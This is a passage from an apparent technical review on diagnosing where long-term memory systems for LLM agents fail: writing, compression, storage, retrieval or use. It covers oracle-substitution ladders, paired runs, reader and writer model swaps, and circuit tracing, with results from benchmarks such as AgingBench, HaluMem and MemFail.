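Here *p* is the accuracy before the edit, *φ* is the share of failures the edit targets, *r* is the fraction of those it repairs, and *h* is the fraction of correct answers it breaks. Suppose accuracy is 80%, and the edit repairs 40% of the failures it targets and breaks 5% of correct answers. If three-quarters of all failures are in the targeted stage, the edit repairs 6% of all questions and breaks 4%, for a gain of 2 points. If only 30% are in that stage, it repairs 2.4% and still breaks 4%, so accuracy falls by 1.6 points. Progress therefore tends to stall once the early edits have fixed the largest group of failures. In 16 of the 18 combinations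 of six methods and three benchmarks, later edits broke at least as many answers as they repaired.

### Keeping only the repairs that last

Testing once before and once after an edit often can't show whether the edit helped. If a fraction *ρ* of *N* outcomes flips between identical runs, the difference between two runs has a noise band of about 2√(*ρ*/*N*). For MemPro, with a flip rate of 8.7% and 154 questions, the band is nearly 5 points. The later edits that the researchers' modified versions of MemPro accepted raised the score by only about 1 point. Detecting them with single runs would take between 2,000 and 12,500 questions, more than LoCoMo has.

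The modified versions added as many as three safeguards. The agent received a list of failures that recurred across runs. If an edit both repaired and broke answers, a second session tried to narrow it. Finally, paired acceptance compared the old and new versions question by question. It counted a repair only if the old version was wrong in both of its runs and the new one was right in both, and a broken answer only if the reverse was true. With *f* repairs and *b* broken answers, the system kept an edit only if (*f* − *b*)/√(*f* + *b*) was at least 1. With four repairs, an edit passes if it broke one answer (1.3) but fails if it broke three (0.4).

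The list of recurring failures raised the share of the agent's targets that were repeatable from 69% to 90%. Narrowing the edits cut the number of answers each one reliably broke from 2.5 to 1.4. In a comparison with five runs of each version, Fang and colleagues measured the gain on questions that the agent had never seen:

| Version of MemPro | Average gain | Spread between runs (standard deviation) |
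|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.2 points | 1.4 |
| Each edit tested twice, no other change | 2.6 points | 2.1 |
| All three safeguards | 4.8 points | 0.8 |

Testing twice didn't help without the other safeguards. The full set gave the highest average and the least variation, but with so few runs the higher average could be chance. The agent also used many more tokens with the safeguards, 375 million compared with 132 million without them in an earlier ten-round run.

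Fang and colleagues also tried adding stage labels to the list of recurring failures. The average gain was 2.6 points with or without the labels, though the team ran the labelled version only once. The labels could guide few repairs, because a model answering from the gold evidence corrected only 5 of the 20 failures that recurred in the starting version.

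## Measuring each stage by replacing it with a perfect one

Giving a model the gold evidence for a failed question shows whether it could have answered. Repeating this for every question in a test, replacing one memory stage at a time with a perfect one, shows how much accuracy each stage loses. Some benchmarks more simply compare each stage's output with what the stage should have produced. Those scores are useful, but a low one is easily mistaken for the cause of the wrong answers.

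### Scoring each stage separately

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains long generated conversations between an assistant and 20 simulated users. It lists nearly 15,000 facts that a memory should keep, marks which of them should replace an earlier fact, and includes 3,467 questions with gold answers. After each session, GPT-4o checks the memory system's extractions and updates against these facts. The shorter version has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user. The longer version adds irrelevant dialogue to the same conversations, bringing them up to a million tokens.

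| System and version | Listed facts extracted | Accuracy of extracted records | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, shorter | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Mem0, longer | 3.2% | 46.0% | 1.5% | 28.1% |
| Supermemory, shorter | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Supermemory, longer | 53.0% | 29.7% | 17.0% | 53.8% |
| MemOS, shorter | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
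| MemOS, longer | 81.9% | 43.8% | 65.3% | 64.4% |

Chen and colleagues attribute most of Mem0's missed updates to failures in extraction. A system can only update a fact it has already extracted, and Mem0 had extracted fewer than half. This makes updating look like Mem0's worst stage, with 74% of updates missed even in the shorter version, but improving the update step alone would gain little. The low rate of wrong updates, under 2% for every system, is also hard to interpret because so few facts reached that step.

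A stage score also counts facts that none of the questions cover. Between the two versions, Mem0's extraction score fell by a factor of 13, but its answer score fell only by about half. Supermemory extracted more of the listed facts in the longer version and the accuracy of its records halved, but its answers hardly changed. The test also has no separate score for retrieval. If a system extracted and updated a fact correctly but still gave a wrong answer, either the search or the model could be at fault.

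MemFail (Garg et al.) avoids the first two problems by checking only the facts a question needs and checking the stages in order. A judge model sees the question, the gold answer, everything in the store and the search results. It checks in turn whether the store has any trace of the fact, whether the record kept the critical details, whether the search returned that record, and whether the answering model used it. The first failed check determines the error's label. These labels matched human labels in 98.4% of cases, and every disagreement was between neighbouring checks.

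Each MemFail task tests particular stages. One puts a conditional rule in a short essay, such as that a man draws elaborate maps "only if he has just finished a negotiation", and its harder version spreads the rule over three separate sentences. All four systems tended to lose the condition when they summarised the harder essays. In another task, a fedora, a beanie and a bucket hat come up in separate conversations, and the system must then say which hats to pack for mixed weather. Most systems failed to retrieve the full set. Because Garg and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke these failures, the results compare systems on the same tasks but don't estimate how often each failure occurs in ordinary use.

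Checking in order stops at the first failure, so if the record is garbled, nobody finds out whether the search would have returned a good one. The Verbatim-RAG baseline suggests that this matters. It stores every conversation word for word, so it can't make storage or summary errors. It did best on the hidden conditions but worst on the hats and on chains of linked facts, because nothing in its store connects scattered statements. It almost never beat all four of the other systems. Removing the errors of one stage made another stage harder, so the only way to learn how much a repair helps is to make it and look at the final answers.

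### A ladder of perfect substitutes

Zhu and colleagues do this in their benchmark, AgingBench. They replace parts of the memory with oracles, which are substitutes that always return the right material, and ask the same questions under three conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives | Stages that can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Whatever the agent's own search returns | Write, retrieve, use |
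| P2 | All the relevant records in the agent's own store | Write, use |
| P3 | The relevant parts of the original conversations | Use |

If P1, P2 and P3 also stand for the accuracy under each condition, the errors are:

- use error = 1 − P3
- write error = P3 − P2
- retrieval error = P2 − P1

At P3 the model has everything it needs, so any remaining error is a use error. P2 brings back the agent's own records, and the drop in accuracy from P3 is the write error, caused by what those records lost. "Write" includes compression here. P1 also brings back the agent's own search, and the drop from P2 is the retrieval error. The three errors add up to 1 − P1, the share of questions the agent gets wrong.

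The oracles deliver their material through the system's usual channel. An agent with a search tool still calls the tool, but it returns the oracle's selection regardless of the query, so the model follows the same steps in each condition and only the material changes.

An oracle needs a record of which parts of a history matter, so Zhu and colleagues generate the histories themselves. Their program plants facts in everyday conversations from six settings, such as household budgeting or a software project, and records where each fact appears. The main histories have 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens, and some longer ones have 200 sessions. In one of the longer histories, the user gives a library membership number early on, and later sessions mention an uncle's and a cousin's membership numbers. The questions ask for a single fact, the end of a chain of facts, the latest value of something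 that keeps changing, or a count.

All the answers are names or numbers, so a program can grade them without a judge model. A strong model that read the whole history answered 99% correctly, which suggests that few questions are flawed. Someone who runs the ladder on real conversations has to screen the questions first, including for those about facts the user never stated, as Ma and colleagues do. No oracle can supply evidence for those facts, so failures on those questions would wrongly count as use errors.

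### What AgingBench found

Zhu and colleagues ran the ladder with gpt-6-luna at sessions 8 and 50. In the six systems for which they list use errors, the model got at most 3% of questions wrong at P3, so almost all the errors came from earlier stages. One of the six, Naive RAG, stores the raw conversation and searches it. Its store still held every planted fact at session 50, but the system answered only 62% of the single-fact questions correctly, so most of its errors on those questions must come from the search. Naive RAG is also a check on the method, because its write error should be zero.

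The same wrong answer can come from different stages. In one example, a user's budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank, while another person, Alex, has an app called CoinWatch that works with StarlingBank. When asked which banking service the user's app works with, six of seven systems answered StarlingBank. Three of them got it right at P2, which places the fault in retrieval, and the other three only at P3, which places it in writing.

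In Naive RAG, the search returned the statements about both banks but missed the parts of the conversation that introduced CoinWatch as Alex's app. The statement about StarlingBank began with "It integrates with", so it read as if it were still about the user's app. Anyone who checked only whether the word "ZephyrBank" reached the prompt would have blamed the model. Mem0 kept records of both apps, but none linked ZephyrBank to PennyTrack, so even a perfect search left the model with the wrong bank. Because a single answer can change on a rerun, the ladder is more reliable when averaged over many questions.

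Accuracy can also fall when an oracle replaces a stage, which makes that stage's error negative. This may happen if the selected evidence leaves out context the model needs, as LazyMem's results with gold passages suggest. Zhu and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval for each error. If the whole interval is below zero, they report an anomaly instead of a stage error.

### The order of replacement matters

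AgingBench always replaces retrieval first. A hypothetical system might have P1 = 0.52, P2 = 0.70 and P3 = 0.91. Its use error is then 1 − 0.91 = 0.09, its write error is 0.91 − 0.70 = 0.21, and its retrieval error is 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18, so writing looks like a slightly bigger problem than retrieval.

Suppose the developers replace writing first, filling the store with perfect records but keeping the agent's own search. Accuracy rises from 0.52 to 0.60, so the write error is now only 0.08, and the retrieval error is 0.91 − 0.60 = 0.31.

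| Order | Write error | Retrieval error | Use error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval replaced first | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Writing replaced first | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Average of the two | 0.145 | 0.245 | 0.09 |

The two orders give different results because some questions need both repairs. Perfect retrieval alone gains 0.18 and perfect writing alone gains 0.08, for a sum of 0.26, but the two together gain 0.39. The other 0.13 comes from questions where the record was bad and the search would have missed even a good one. Whichever stage the developers replace second is credited with this 0.13.

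Averaging over the orders splits the 0.13 equally, which gives 0.145 for writing and 0.245 for retrieval. The Shapley value in game theory uses the same idea, dividing a joint gain among players by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. This assumes that every order deserves equal weight, and so that two stages share the blame equally when a question needs both repairs. Nothing in the data confirms that. The average is a fair way to divide up the errors, but it doesn't predict what a repair will achieve. A team should expect a gain of at most 0.18 from fixing only retrieval, or at most 0.08 from fixing only writing.

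The average also needs the extra measurement, 0.60, which depends on the form of the perfect records. They could be the original messages or short statements of single facts, and the agent's search may work much better on one than the other. The use stage comes last in both orders because it is hard to build a perfect user of imperfect evidence. Each additional replaceable stage doubles the number of combinations to test, so *n* stages have 2ⁿ combinations. Zhu and colleagues run a single order and use the result to identify a candidate stage for repair, without claiming an exact causal breakdown.

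### Should the oracle return competing facts?

A perfect search could return only the user's library number, or the uncle's and the cousin's as well. Zhu and colleagues chose to include the competing facts without marking which one is right, so picking the wrong number counts as a use error. If the oracle returned only the right number, accuracy at P2 and P3 would rise because the model would have nothing to confuse it, and the same confusion in normal use would count as a retrieval error. That would fit Jiang and colleagues' rule that misleading extra records are a retrieval fault.

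AgingBench includes a variant of P3 without the competing facts, so the difference between the two versions measures how often the model fails to tell facts apart. The choice of version hardly matters for gpt-6-luna, whose use errors are at most 3%. Including competing facts matters more in *A-TMA*, which tested questions about facts that had changed, such as a user's old and new address. For one simulated user, the memory system Graphiti/Zep had an evidence-support score of 81.2% but answered only 42.5% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 72.5% with an overlay that labels each record as current, historical or part of a change. The overlay also affects which records the search selects, so the labels may not account for the whole gain. An oracle that returned only the requested address would hide any failure to tell the old address from the new one.

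Real search results also contain records that have nothing to do with the question. To measure their effect, Zhu and colleagues mixed the original evidence into whatever the model would normally have seen. These are the use errors at session 50:

| Memory system | Original evidence alone | Evidence mixed into the usual context |
|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LightMem, which extracts facts | 0.02 | 0.12 |
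| Mem0, which extracts and updates facts | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Self-managed, a notebook the model edits | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Summarize, which rewrites one summary after each session | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Consolidating, which summarises all but the latest session | 0.03 | 0.14 |

With Mem0's usual context, the model got a fifth of the questions wrong even when the original evidence was included. So 1 − P3 is a lower bound on use errors in practice. For Mem0, much of the use error above that bound probably counts as retrieval error on the ladder, because P2 also removes the clutter.

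### Memories with no search step

The last three systems in the table put their whole memory into the prompt. They have no search to replace, so there is no P2. The ladder therefore gives only a combined error for writing and retrieval, P3 − P1. Zhu and colleagues separate the two by checking whether the correct value appears anywhere in the memory. If it doesn't, they count a write error. If it does and the model misses it, they count a read error, their name for a retrieval error.

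This check can mislead when a note keeps the value but loses its meaning. In one history, a user planning to buy skincare products mentioned being loyal to VelvetEssence. A notebook maintained by gpt-4o-mini recorded VelvetEssence as the user's "preferred store". From session 12 onward, when asked for the user's favourite cosmetics brand, the model answered MoonAura, which was a neighbour's favourite and the only brand whose note mentioned cosmetics. VelvetEssence was still in the notebook, so the rule would count this as a read error, even though the mistake began when the model wrote the note. A record that has lost the word "only" would cause the same problem.

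### Compression errors that look like write errors

Summarize lost the same fact in a different way. The first summary stated it correctly, but as the summary grew, the line about VelvetEssence moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the text. The summary then kept exceeding its word limit, the system cut off the end, and by session 35 the line was gone. This is a compression fault, but it counts as a write error on the ladder because the fact is in the conversation and missing from the store.

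AgingBench partly separates losses in writing from losses in rewriting by checking when facts disappear. It plants all the single facts in the first eight sessions. Zhu and colleagues count a fact as lost in writing if it is missing at session 8, and as lost in rewriting if it disappears later. The first group still includes some facts lost in rewriting, because a system that rewrites its memory after every session can record a fact in session 1 and lose it by session 5.

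Developers who keep every version of a record can add a condition between P2 and P3 that gives the model the first version of each relevant record. The gain over P2 is the compression error, and the remaining gap to P3 is the write error. If the invented system above scored 0.85 in this condition, the 0.21 counted above as write error would split into 0.15 from compression and 0.06 from writing.

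### Evidence without a plan

AgingBench's main questions specify the fact to recall, such as "Who is my current nutritionist?" In practice a user is more likely to ask for an email to the nutritionist and assume the agent knows the name. When Zhu and colleagues rephrased the questions as tasks like this, accuracy fell in every system they tested. In systems with a search step, most of the additional loss occurred in retrieval, because the request doesn't make clear what to look up. Systems that keep the memory in the prompt more often had the fact but failed to use it. A stage profile therefore applies only to the kind of request used to measure it.

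Tasks also leave more room for error after the model has the evidence. *Know It, Act on It* separates these errors with two oracles. The first gives the model the conversation in which the user revealed a preference, and the second states the preference outright, as in "This user has a pollen allergy". If the model succeeds with the first, the original failure was in retrieval. If it succeeds only with the second, it failed to infer the preference from the conversation. If it succeeds with neither, it failed to apply the preference even when told it directly.

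*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PraxisMemBench, a benchmark that runs an agent through 25 sessions with each of 20 simulated users. Most of its tasks require the agent to remember both something about the user and how to carry out the task. In one, a user asks the agent to move a pending order from her personal card to the payment method that fits her "work context". The agent has to remember to check the order's status and list the available cards before changing anything. It also has to know enough about her job to choose the card for her trust-and-safety project over two other work cards.

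The benchmark has two oracles. One supplies exactly the memories that the task needs. The other adds a plan, which lists the tools to call, in order, and where each input should come from. The plan doesn't include the final answer, the finished document or anything the agent has to look up in the application. The figures are the share of sessions in which the agent met the memory requirements:

| Task | Memories only | Memories and a plan |
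|---|---|---|
| Operating an application | 83.9% | 94.1% |
| Producing a document or saved entry | 77.4% | 95.7% |
| Answering questions about the user | 99.3% | 100% |

With the memories alone, the agent answered almost every question about the user but failed in 16% of the application tasks. On the ladder, all of those failures would count as use errors. Adding the plan removed well over half of them, which suggests that the agent often had the right facts and instructions but couldn't turn them into the right steps. But the plan also does part of the agent's work, so the gain doesn't prove that planning was the only difficulty. Qin and colleagues report one run per condition, so small differences such as the 0.7 points in the last row could be due to chance.

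They also compare results from other benchmarks that supplied perfect memories. The best model answered 92.4% of LongMemEval's questions from gold evidence. On VitaBench 2.0, where agents must act on a user's preferences, no model scored above 52.7% even with the preferences supplied. A high use error on a difficult task is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the memory.

### Store faults need a paired run

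None of the ladder's conditions isolates the store stage. If an expiry rule deletes the record of the peanut allergy, the agent fails at P2 but succeeds at P3, because the March conversation still mentions the allergy. An agent that never recorded the allergy would show the same pattern, so the ladder classifies both failures as write errors.

Zhu and colleagues measure events that affect the store with a pair of runs. Both runs process the same history, but the event happens in only one of them. Taking the facts that were in memory once the writing phase was over, they calculate:

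event loss = share still in memory without the event − share still in memory with it

Suppose a memory holds 200 facts before an expiry rule takes effect. By the end, 180 remain in the run without the rule and 150 in the run with it. The event loss is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. Comparing before and after in only the second run would give 0.25, because that figure includes 20 facts that ordinary rewriting would have lost anyway.

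Zhu and colleagues have used this design only for replacing the model that maintains the memory, but it would work equally well for deletions, migrations and clean-ups. Both runs should start from the same saved copy of the store, because rebuilding a memory can produce different records by chance. If the system keeps rewriting its memory after the change, the two runs can still diverge at random, so the pair is worth repeating several times.

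Counting the surviving facts can miss damage. A migration might keep the text of every record but corrupt the numerical representations that the search relies on. The event loss would be zero, but the agent could no longer find anything. Running the ladder on both copies would catch this, because the retrieval error would be higher in the migrated copy.

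## Telling the memory's faults from the base model's

A use error on the oracle ladder covers only the model's mistakes at the answering step. In many systems the same model also wrote and merged the records, and using a better model to answer can't fix a bad record written earlier.

To blame the model for a failed call, an investigator needs to show that the input contained what the model needed, that the output was wrong, and that the mistake recurs when the call is repeated. If a different model gets the same input right, the original model is at fault. If every model tested fails, the prompt may be at fault, or the task may be too hard for all of them. The following four tests apply these criteria.

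| Test | What stays fixed | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the original evidence | The answering model | The model can answer, so the memory lost, altered or buried the evidence |
| Change only the model that reads | The records and the search results | The evidence was there and the original model misused it |
| Change only the model that writes | The conversations, the search and the reader | The original model wrote or rewrote the records badly |
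| Put the whole history in the prompt | The answering model | The memory lost or hid something the model could have used |

An answer that stays wrong is harder to interpret, because the replacement may have the same weakness as the original.

### Changing only the model that reads

The new reader should get the saved prompt word for word. Many agents write their own search queries, so a new model that runs the whole task will also search differently, and any improvement could come from retrieval.

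*MemTrace: Probing What Final Accuracy Misses in Long-Term Memory* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that changed only the model answering the questions. (This benchmark is unrelated to Deng and colleagues' attribution method of the same name.) Some of the questions assert something false about the user, which the agent should correct from memory. With records retrieved by Mem0, gpt-4o-mini corrected the false claim in 14.6% of these questions and declined to answer most of the others. Gemini-3-Flash corrected it in 59.8%. With another memory system, REMem, changing the model raised the figure from 35.1% to 60.1%. Much of the needed evidence must therefore have been in the prompt already.

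With HippoRAG-v2, which retrieves raw passages, the same change lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 69.9%. Which reader is better can depend on the memory system, so the test has to use records from the system under investigation.

Even Mem0's 45-point gain doesn't mean that gpt-4o-mini caused all the errors. In a smaller check with three users, Long and colleagues showed the model the search's similarity score for each record. With the same model and the same memory, accuracy on the false-premise questions rose from 13.3% to 26.3%, so some of the errors came from how the harness presented the records. However, Gemini-3-Flash gave more made-up answers when it could see the scores.

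### Changing only the model that writes

Zhu and colleagues isolated the writer's effect in their model replacement experiment. After 30 of 50 sessions, they had a different model take over all the writing, starting with the existing memory unchanged. They kept the same reader, and a control run kept the original writer throughout.

Systems that keep separate records hardly changed. The table covers the three systems that rewrite their memory. It shows the extra share of early facts each had lost by session 50 compared with the control, in percentage points. A negative number means the new writer preserved more facts than the old one would have.

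| Change of writer | Self-managed notebook | Summarize | Consolidating |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini to gpt-6-luna | −21 | −3 | +7 |
| gpt-6-luna to gpt-4o-mini | +18 | +24 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 to 4.5 | 0 | −5 | −4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.5 | −1 | +22 | +64 |

(The paper doesn't state the direction of the Claude changes outright. The table assumes that it lists them under the original writer, as it does for the GPT models.)

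The notebook results are the easiest to explain, because gpt-4o-mini edits notes poorly. In one history, it deleted 86 notes in a single update and left five. The deleted notes included the user's favourite cosmetics brand, which no reader, however strong, could have recovered from what remained. The notebook kept more facts when gpt-6-luna edited it than when gpt-4o-mini did.

The largest loss came from an upgrade, when Haiku 5.5 took over the Consolidating memory that Haiku 4.5 had built. The share of facts lost was 64 percentage points higher than in the control run. A memory that Haiku 4.5 maintained throughout lost 30% of its facts, while one that Haiku 5.5 maintained throughout lost 88%, so the new model seems to have handled the inherited memory much as it handles its own. Summarize shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. A team that judged the new model only by its answers would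 have had no warning of the loss.

Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, though a 64-point difference would be hard to explain that way. The GPT results are averages over 18 histories that vary a lot. The 24-point loss for Summarize has a standard deviation of 50 points, so the loss is only about twice its standard error. The runs with Haiku 4.5 used only 12 histories.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from these results and the comparison of whole systems that a stronger model repairs only the stages it performs. But an upgrade won't necessarily improve those stages, as the Consolidating results show.

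### Putting the whole history in the prompt

Comparing the agent with the same model reading the full history is the easiest of the four tests to run because it needs no gold evidence. Zhu and colleagues did this for single-fact questions at session 50, when the history had reached about 122,000 tokens.

| Model | Full history | Naive RAG | Self-managed notebook | Consolidating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
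| gpt-4o-mini | 8% | 58% | 19% | 7% |
| gpt-5-nano | 32% | 44% | 18% | 4% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 79% | 62% | 88% | 6% |
| gpt-6-luna | 94% | 62% | 87% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 69% | 92% | 8% |

gpt-6-luna answers 94% of the questions when given the full history but only 62% when it relies on Naive RAG's search, so the search lowers its score by at least 32 percentage points.

The same comparison would mislead for gpt-4o-mini, because the model does badly with long prompts. At session 8, when the history was short, it answered 93% of these questions from the full text. Once the history was longer, it scored 8% with the full text and 58% with the search. Those later scores alone might suggest that the model can't answer such questions and that the memory is working well. *Know It, Act on It* reports a similar result. Given the full history, GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% of the preferences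 it could recall, compared with 54.6% when it used Mem0. A correct answer from the full history is therefore good evidence that the memory is at fault. If the answer is wrong, the memory may still be at fault, and the investigator needs to test the model again with only the relevant passages.

Even a strong model can get some questions wrong when it has all the evidence. Zhu and colleagues asked gpt-6-luna how many versions a fact had gone through, such as how many coworking spaces a user had switched between over 200 sessions. With six versions it was right 92% of the time. With thirty it was right 6% of the time, although it could still name the current version in 83% of cases. The evidence was all in the prompt, so this is a use fault. The easiest repair may still be in the memory, where the harness could add one to a counter at every change so that the model doesn't have to count.

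### Taking the memory away

Sometimes a model answers wrongly with memory but would have been right without it. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes questions for which something the user once said is a tempting but wrong guide to the answer. For instance, a user's fondness for a city is not evidence that it is a capital. On factual questions of this kind, Qwen3-8B scored 49% without memory and between 26% and 36% with each of seven memory systems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 74% to between 56% and 63%.

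The base model evidently knew some answers that it got wrong with the memory attached. Yet the record may be accurate, since the user does like the city. Xiang and colleagues treat this as the model's misuse of what it retrieved, while under Jiang and colleagues' rule a misleading extra record is a retrieval fault. Either leaving the record out of the search results or teaching the model to ignore it could fix the error.

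### Which stage fails most

Five studies that tried to find the weakest stage give very different impressions.

| Study | System and model | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks* | Nine combinations of writing and search, GPT-5-mini | 1,540 LoCoMo questions | Accuracy differs by 20 points between search methods, and reportedly by 3 to 8 between ways of writing |
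| Jiang and colleagues | Their own system, a 4-billion-parameter model | 467 failures, of which they traced 394 to a stage | 62% of the 394 began before the answer |
| Xiang and colleagues | Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem, Qwen3-8B | Errors on questions where memory can mislead | 61–62% came after successful retrieval |
| *Know It, Act on It* | Mem0, GPT-4o-mini | 722 cases where the agent recalled a preference but didn't act on it | 53% comprehension, 31% retrieval, 16% application |
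| Long and colleagues | 13 systems, most with gpt-4o-mini | 80 hard questions about how a fact changed | Supplying the evidence raised accuracy from 16.9% to 82.5% |

The first two studies point to the memory and the next two to the model. Long and colleagues also blame the use of evidence, although their own result could support the opposite conclusion. Much of the disagreement comes from the studies counting different things in different cases.

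In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao combined three ways of writing memories (raw three-turn chunks, extracted facts and session summaries) with three search methods (keywords, similarity of meaning, and both combined, with a model reordering the results). They classed 11% to 46% of all questions as retrieval failures, depending on the combination, and only 4% to 8% as failures to use the evidence. But they also counted cases where the store no longer held the needed detail as retrieval failures.

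Raw chunks offer a rough way to separate writing losses from search failures, because chunking discards nothing. With similarity search, retrieval failures affected 15.8% of questions for raw chunks and 21.2% for extracted facts. If the search works equally well on both, the extra 5.4 points are writing losses, which make up about a quarter of the failures labelled as retrieval for extracted facts. The other two search methods also give about a quarter. However, the experiment can't rule out that short facts are harder to find.

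The 20-point effect of retrieval also depends on which search methods are compared. Average accuracy was 57.1% with keyword search, 73.4% with similarity search and 77.2% with the two combined. Without keyword search, the choice of search method changes accuracy by about 4 points on average, while the choice of writing method changes it by about 8. The paper's reported range of 3 to 8 points for writing is also too narrow, since accuracy with keyword search differed by 13 points between extracted facts (49.4%) and summaries (62.7%). The study shows that keyword search alone works badly on these conversations, but it gives much less support to the broader claim that retrieval matters more than writing.

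"Use" is an equally loose category. Long and colleagues conclude that failures come from unused evidence about ten times as often as from unreachable evidence. A simple search of the original sessions found the right session for 279 of the 300 questions they checked, but the system they were checking had answered 220 of those 279 wrongly. Because this search stood in for each memory system's own, it couldn't show whether the system had retrieved the evidence or had ever written it to memory. A fact that Mem0 failed to extract would count as reachable but unused.

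When the researchers gave gpt-4o-mini the evidence directly, it answered most of the hard questions. By the first test in this section, the fault therefore lies mostly in what the memory system delivered to the model, or in the irrelevant material that came with it, rather than in the model itself.

**Case selection.** *Know It, Act on It* traces only failures in which the agent could recall the preference when asked directly. This leaves out most cases where Mem0 never stored the preference. Judging by the recall scores, Mem0 failed the direct question in roughly 1,190 of 3,000 cases, more than the 722 failures the study traced. The study's 53% is therefore a share of the failures where the agent knew the preference but didn't act on it, not of all memory failures.

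Every system had already failed half of the 80 hard questions in Long and colleagues' test, so the starting score on that half was zero, and some of those answers would probably have improved on a plain rerun. The researchers chose the other half because the fact had changed. Scores on those questions still rose from 33.8% to 80.0%, so choosing failed questions can't explain the whole gain.

Jiang and colleagues left out fewer failures, but excluding them could still affect the result. If all 73 failures they didn't trace began in the answer, the share that began earlier would fall from 62% to 52%.

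**Question types.** The best evidence that the questions themselves change the result comes from Xiang and colleagues, who applied the same kind of check to other benchmarks before building their own. On LoCoMo, LongMemEval and two others, the model lacked the evidence and answered wrongly on 47% to 66% of questions, and had the evidence but still answered wrongly on only 6% to 14%. On their own benchmark, most errors came after retrieval.

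The model can answer most questions in the older benchmarks by repeating a retrieved fact. The new benchmark requires it to decide whether a memory is current or relevant. Mem0 answered correctly 53% of the time when the search returned only a user's updated preference, but only 26% of the time when it also returned the old one.

The cause of a failure also depends on how the user expressed the preference. In *Know It, Act on It*, retrieval caused 49% of the traced failures when the user had stated the preference outright. When the preference was only a passing detail, such as sneezing mentioned in an email that the user wanted polished, retrieval caused 11% and comprehension caused 70%.

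**Systems and models.** An average across systems can also hide the fact that they fail for different reasons. In some of Xiang and colleagues' questions, a user's preference conflicts with better evidence, such as when another laptop has better specifications than the user's favourite. A-Mem always retrieved both the preference and the evidence, but Qwen3-8B still answered only 26% of the questions correctly. LightMem retrieved only the misleading preference in 89% of cases and got none of those right. A-Mem therefore mainly needs a better model to read what it retrieves, while LightMem mainly needs better search.

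The base model makes as large a difference. Qwen3-8B answered 0.7% of these questions correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 59.7% when each had the full dialogue in the prompt and no memory system. A study that used only the smaller model would find far more use errors than one that used the larger.

### What can be generalised

No stage is the weakest in general, and a percentage from one of these studies shouldn't be applied to another system. The studies agree better when compared on similar questions. For direct questions about a single fact, a capable model usually answers correctly if the evidence reaches it. Zhu and colleagues found use errors of at most 3% with clean evidence, and the low rates of use failure on LoCoMo are consistent with this. Most losses on such questions happen in writing, rewriting or search, and which of these causes the most depends on the memory design.

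Use faults become common when the model has to judge the evidence as well as read it, for instance when two records conflict, a preference is only implied, or the user asks for a task without mentioning the relevant fact. The request for the September dinner menu didn't mention the allergy, so an investigator who only asks the agent "Am I allergic to anything?" could miss the failure.

These conclusions rest mostly on synthetic conversations and on small or older models. Stronger reader models will probably reduce use faults first, as they did on the laptop questions, and leave most of the search faults in systems like Naive RAG.

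### Looking inside the model

All of these tests examine only the base model's inputs and outputs. Mao and colleagues looked inside four Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to see whether writing, managing and reading memory use different internal mechanisms. They used prompts from Mem0. Managing means choosing whether to add, update, delete or keep a record, and reading means answering from retrieved records.

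Their method replaces part of each layer with a trained substitute that expresses the layer's calculation as a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. For each operation, they traced which features contributed to the model's output in cases it got right, and kept the ones that recurred. These features and the links between them form a *circuit*. They then switched off the circuit's ten most recurrent features on new examples, and separately switched off ten random features from the same layers. The difference between the two effects on the probability of the model's original output measures how much the circuit matters.

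| Model size (parameters) | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | not detectable | 0.26 | not detectable |
| 4 billion | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 14 billion | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The circuit for managing records is detectable in the smallest model, while the circuits for writing and reading appear only at 4 billion parameters. Two models from another family, Gemma-3, show the same order. Choosing one of four actions is easier than extracting a fact, so a small model may issue valid commands without being able to judge what it is storing. The 0.6-billion-parameter model that overwrote a fact about a car with a hiking preference is consistent with this.

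The order isn't universal. With A-Mem's prompts, which ask for structured notes, the writing circuit is detectable at 0.6 billion parameters too. A circuit may also be present even when it isn't detectable. The smallest model still answered 34% of questions correctly, and the method doesn't trace the model's attention mechanism, which moves information between words. The figures for larger models are lower partly because only ten features were measured. Switching off a hundred raised the writing figure for the 8-billion-parameter model from 0.22 to 0.36.

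In models with at least 4 billion parameters, writing and reading memories share a cluster of features in the late layers. The base model already uses these features to keep its output tied to the text it is given, even without a memory system. A model that does this poorly may therefore write bad records and also misread good ones, in which case some "memory faults" and "model faults" would have the same cause.

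Mao and colleagues also used the circuits to locate silent failures, where a fluent answer gives no sign of what went wrong. They took the final prompt of each failed question and switched off the features for writing, managing and reading in turn. They blamed the operation whose features, when switched off, most lowered the probability of the model's answer. The method was right for 57.1% of failures at 4 billion parameters, 76.2% at 8 billion and 70.4% at 14 billion.

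At 8 billion parameters, a language model that read the full trace correctly labeled 73.1% of the same 193 failures. The gap is about six cases, too few to show that the circuits work better. The reference labels are also uncertain, because they came partly from a model that agreed with human reviewers 79% to 84% of the time. The circuit method has no separate label for a failed search, and it needs access to the model's internals.

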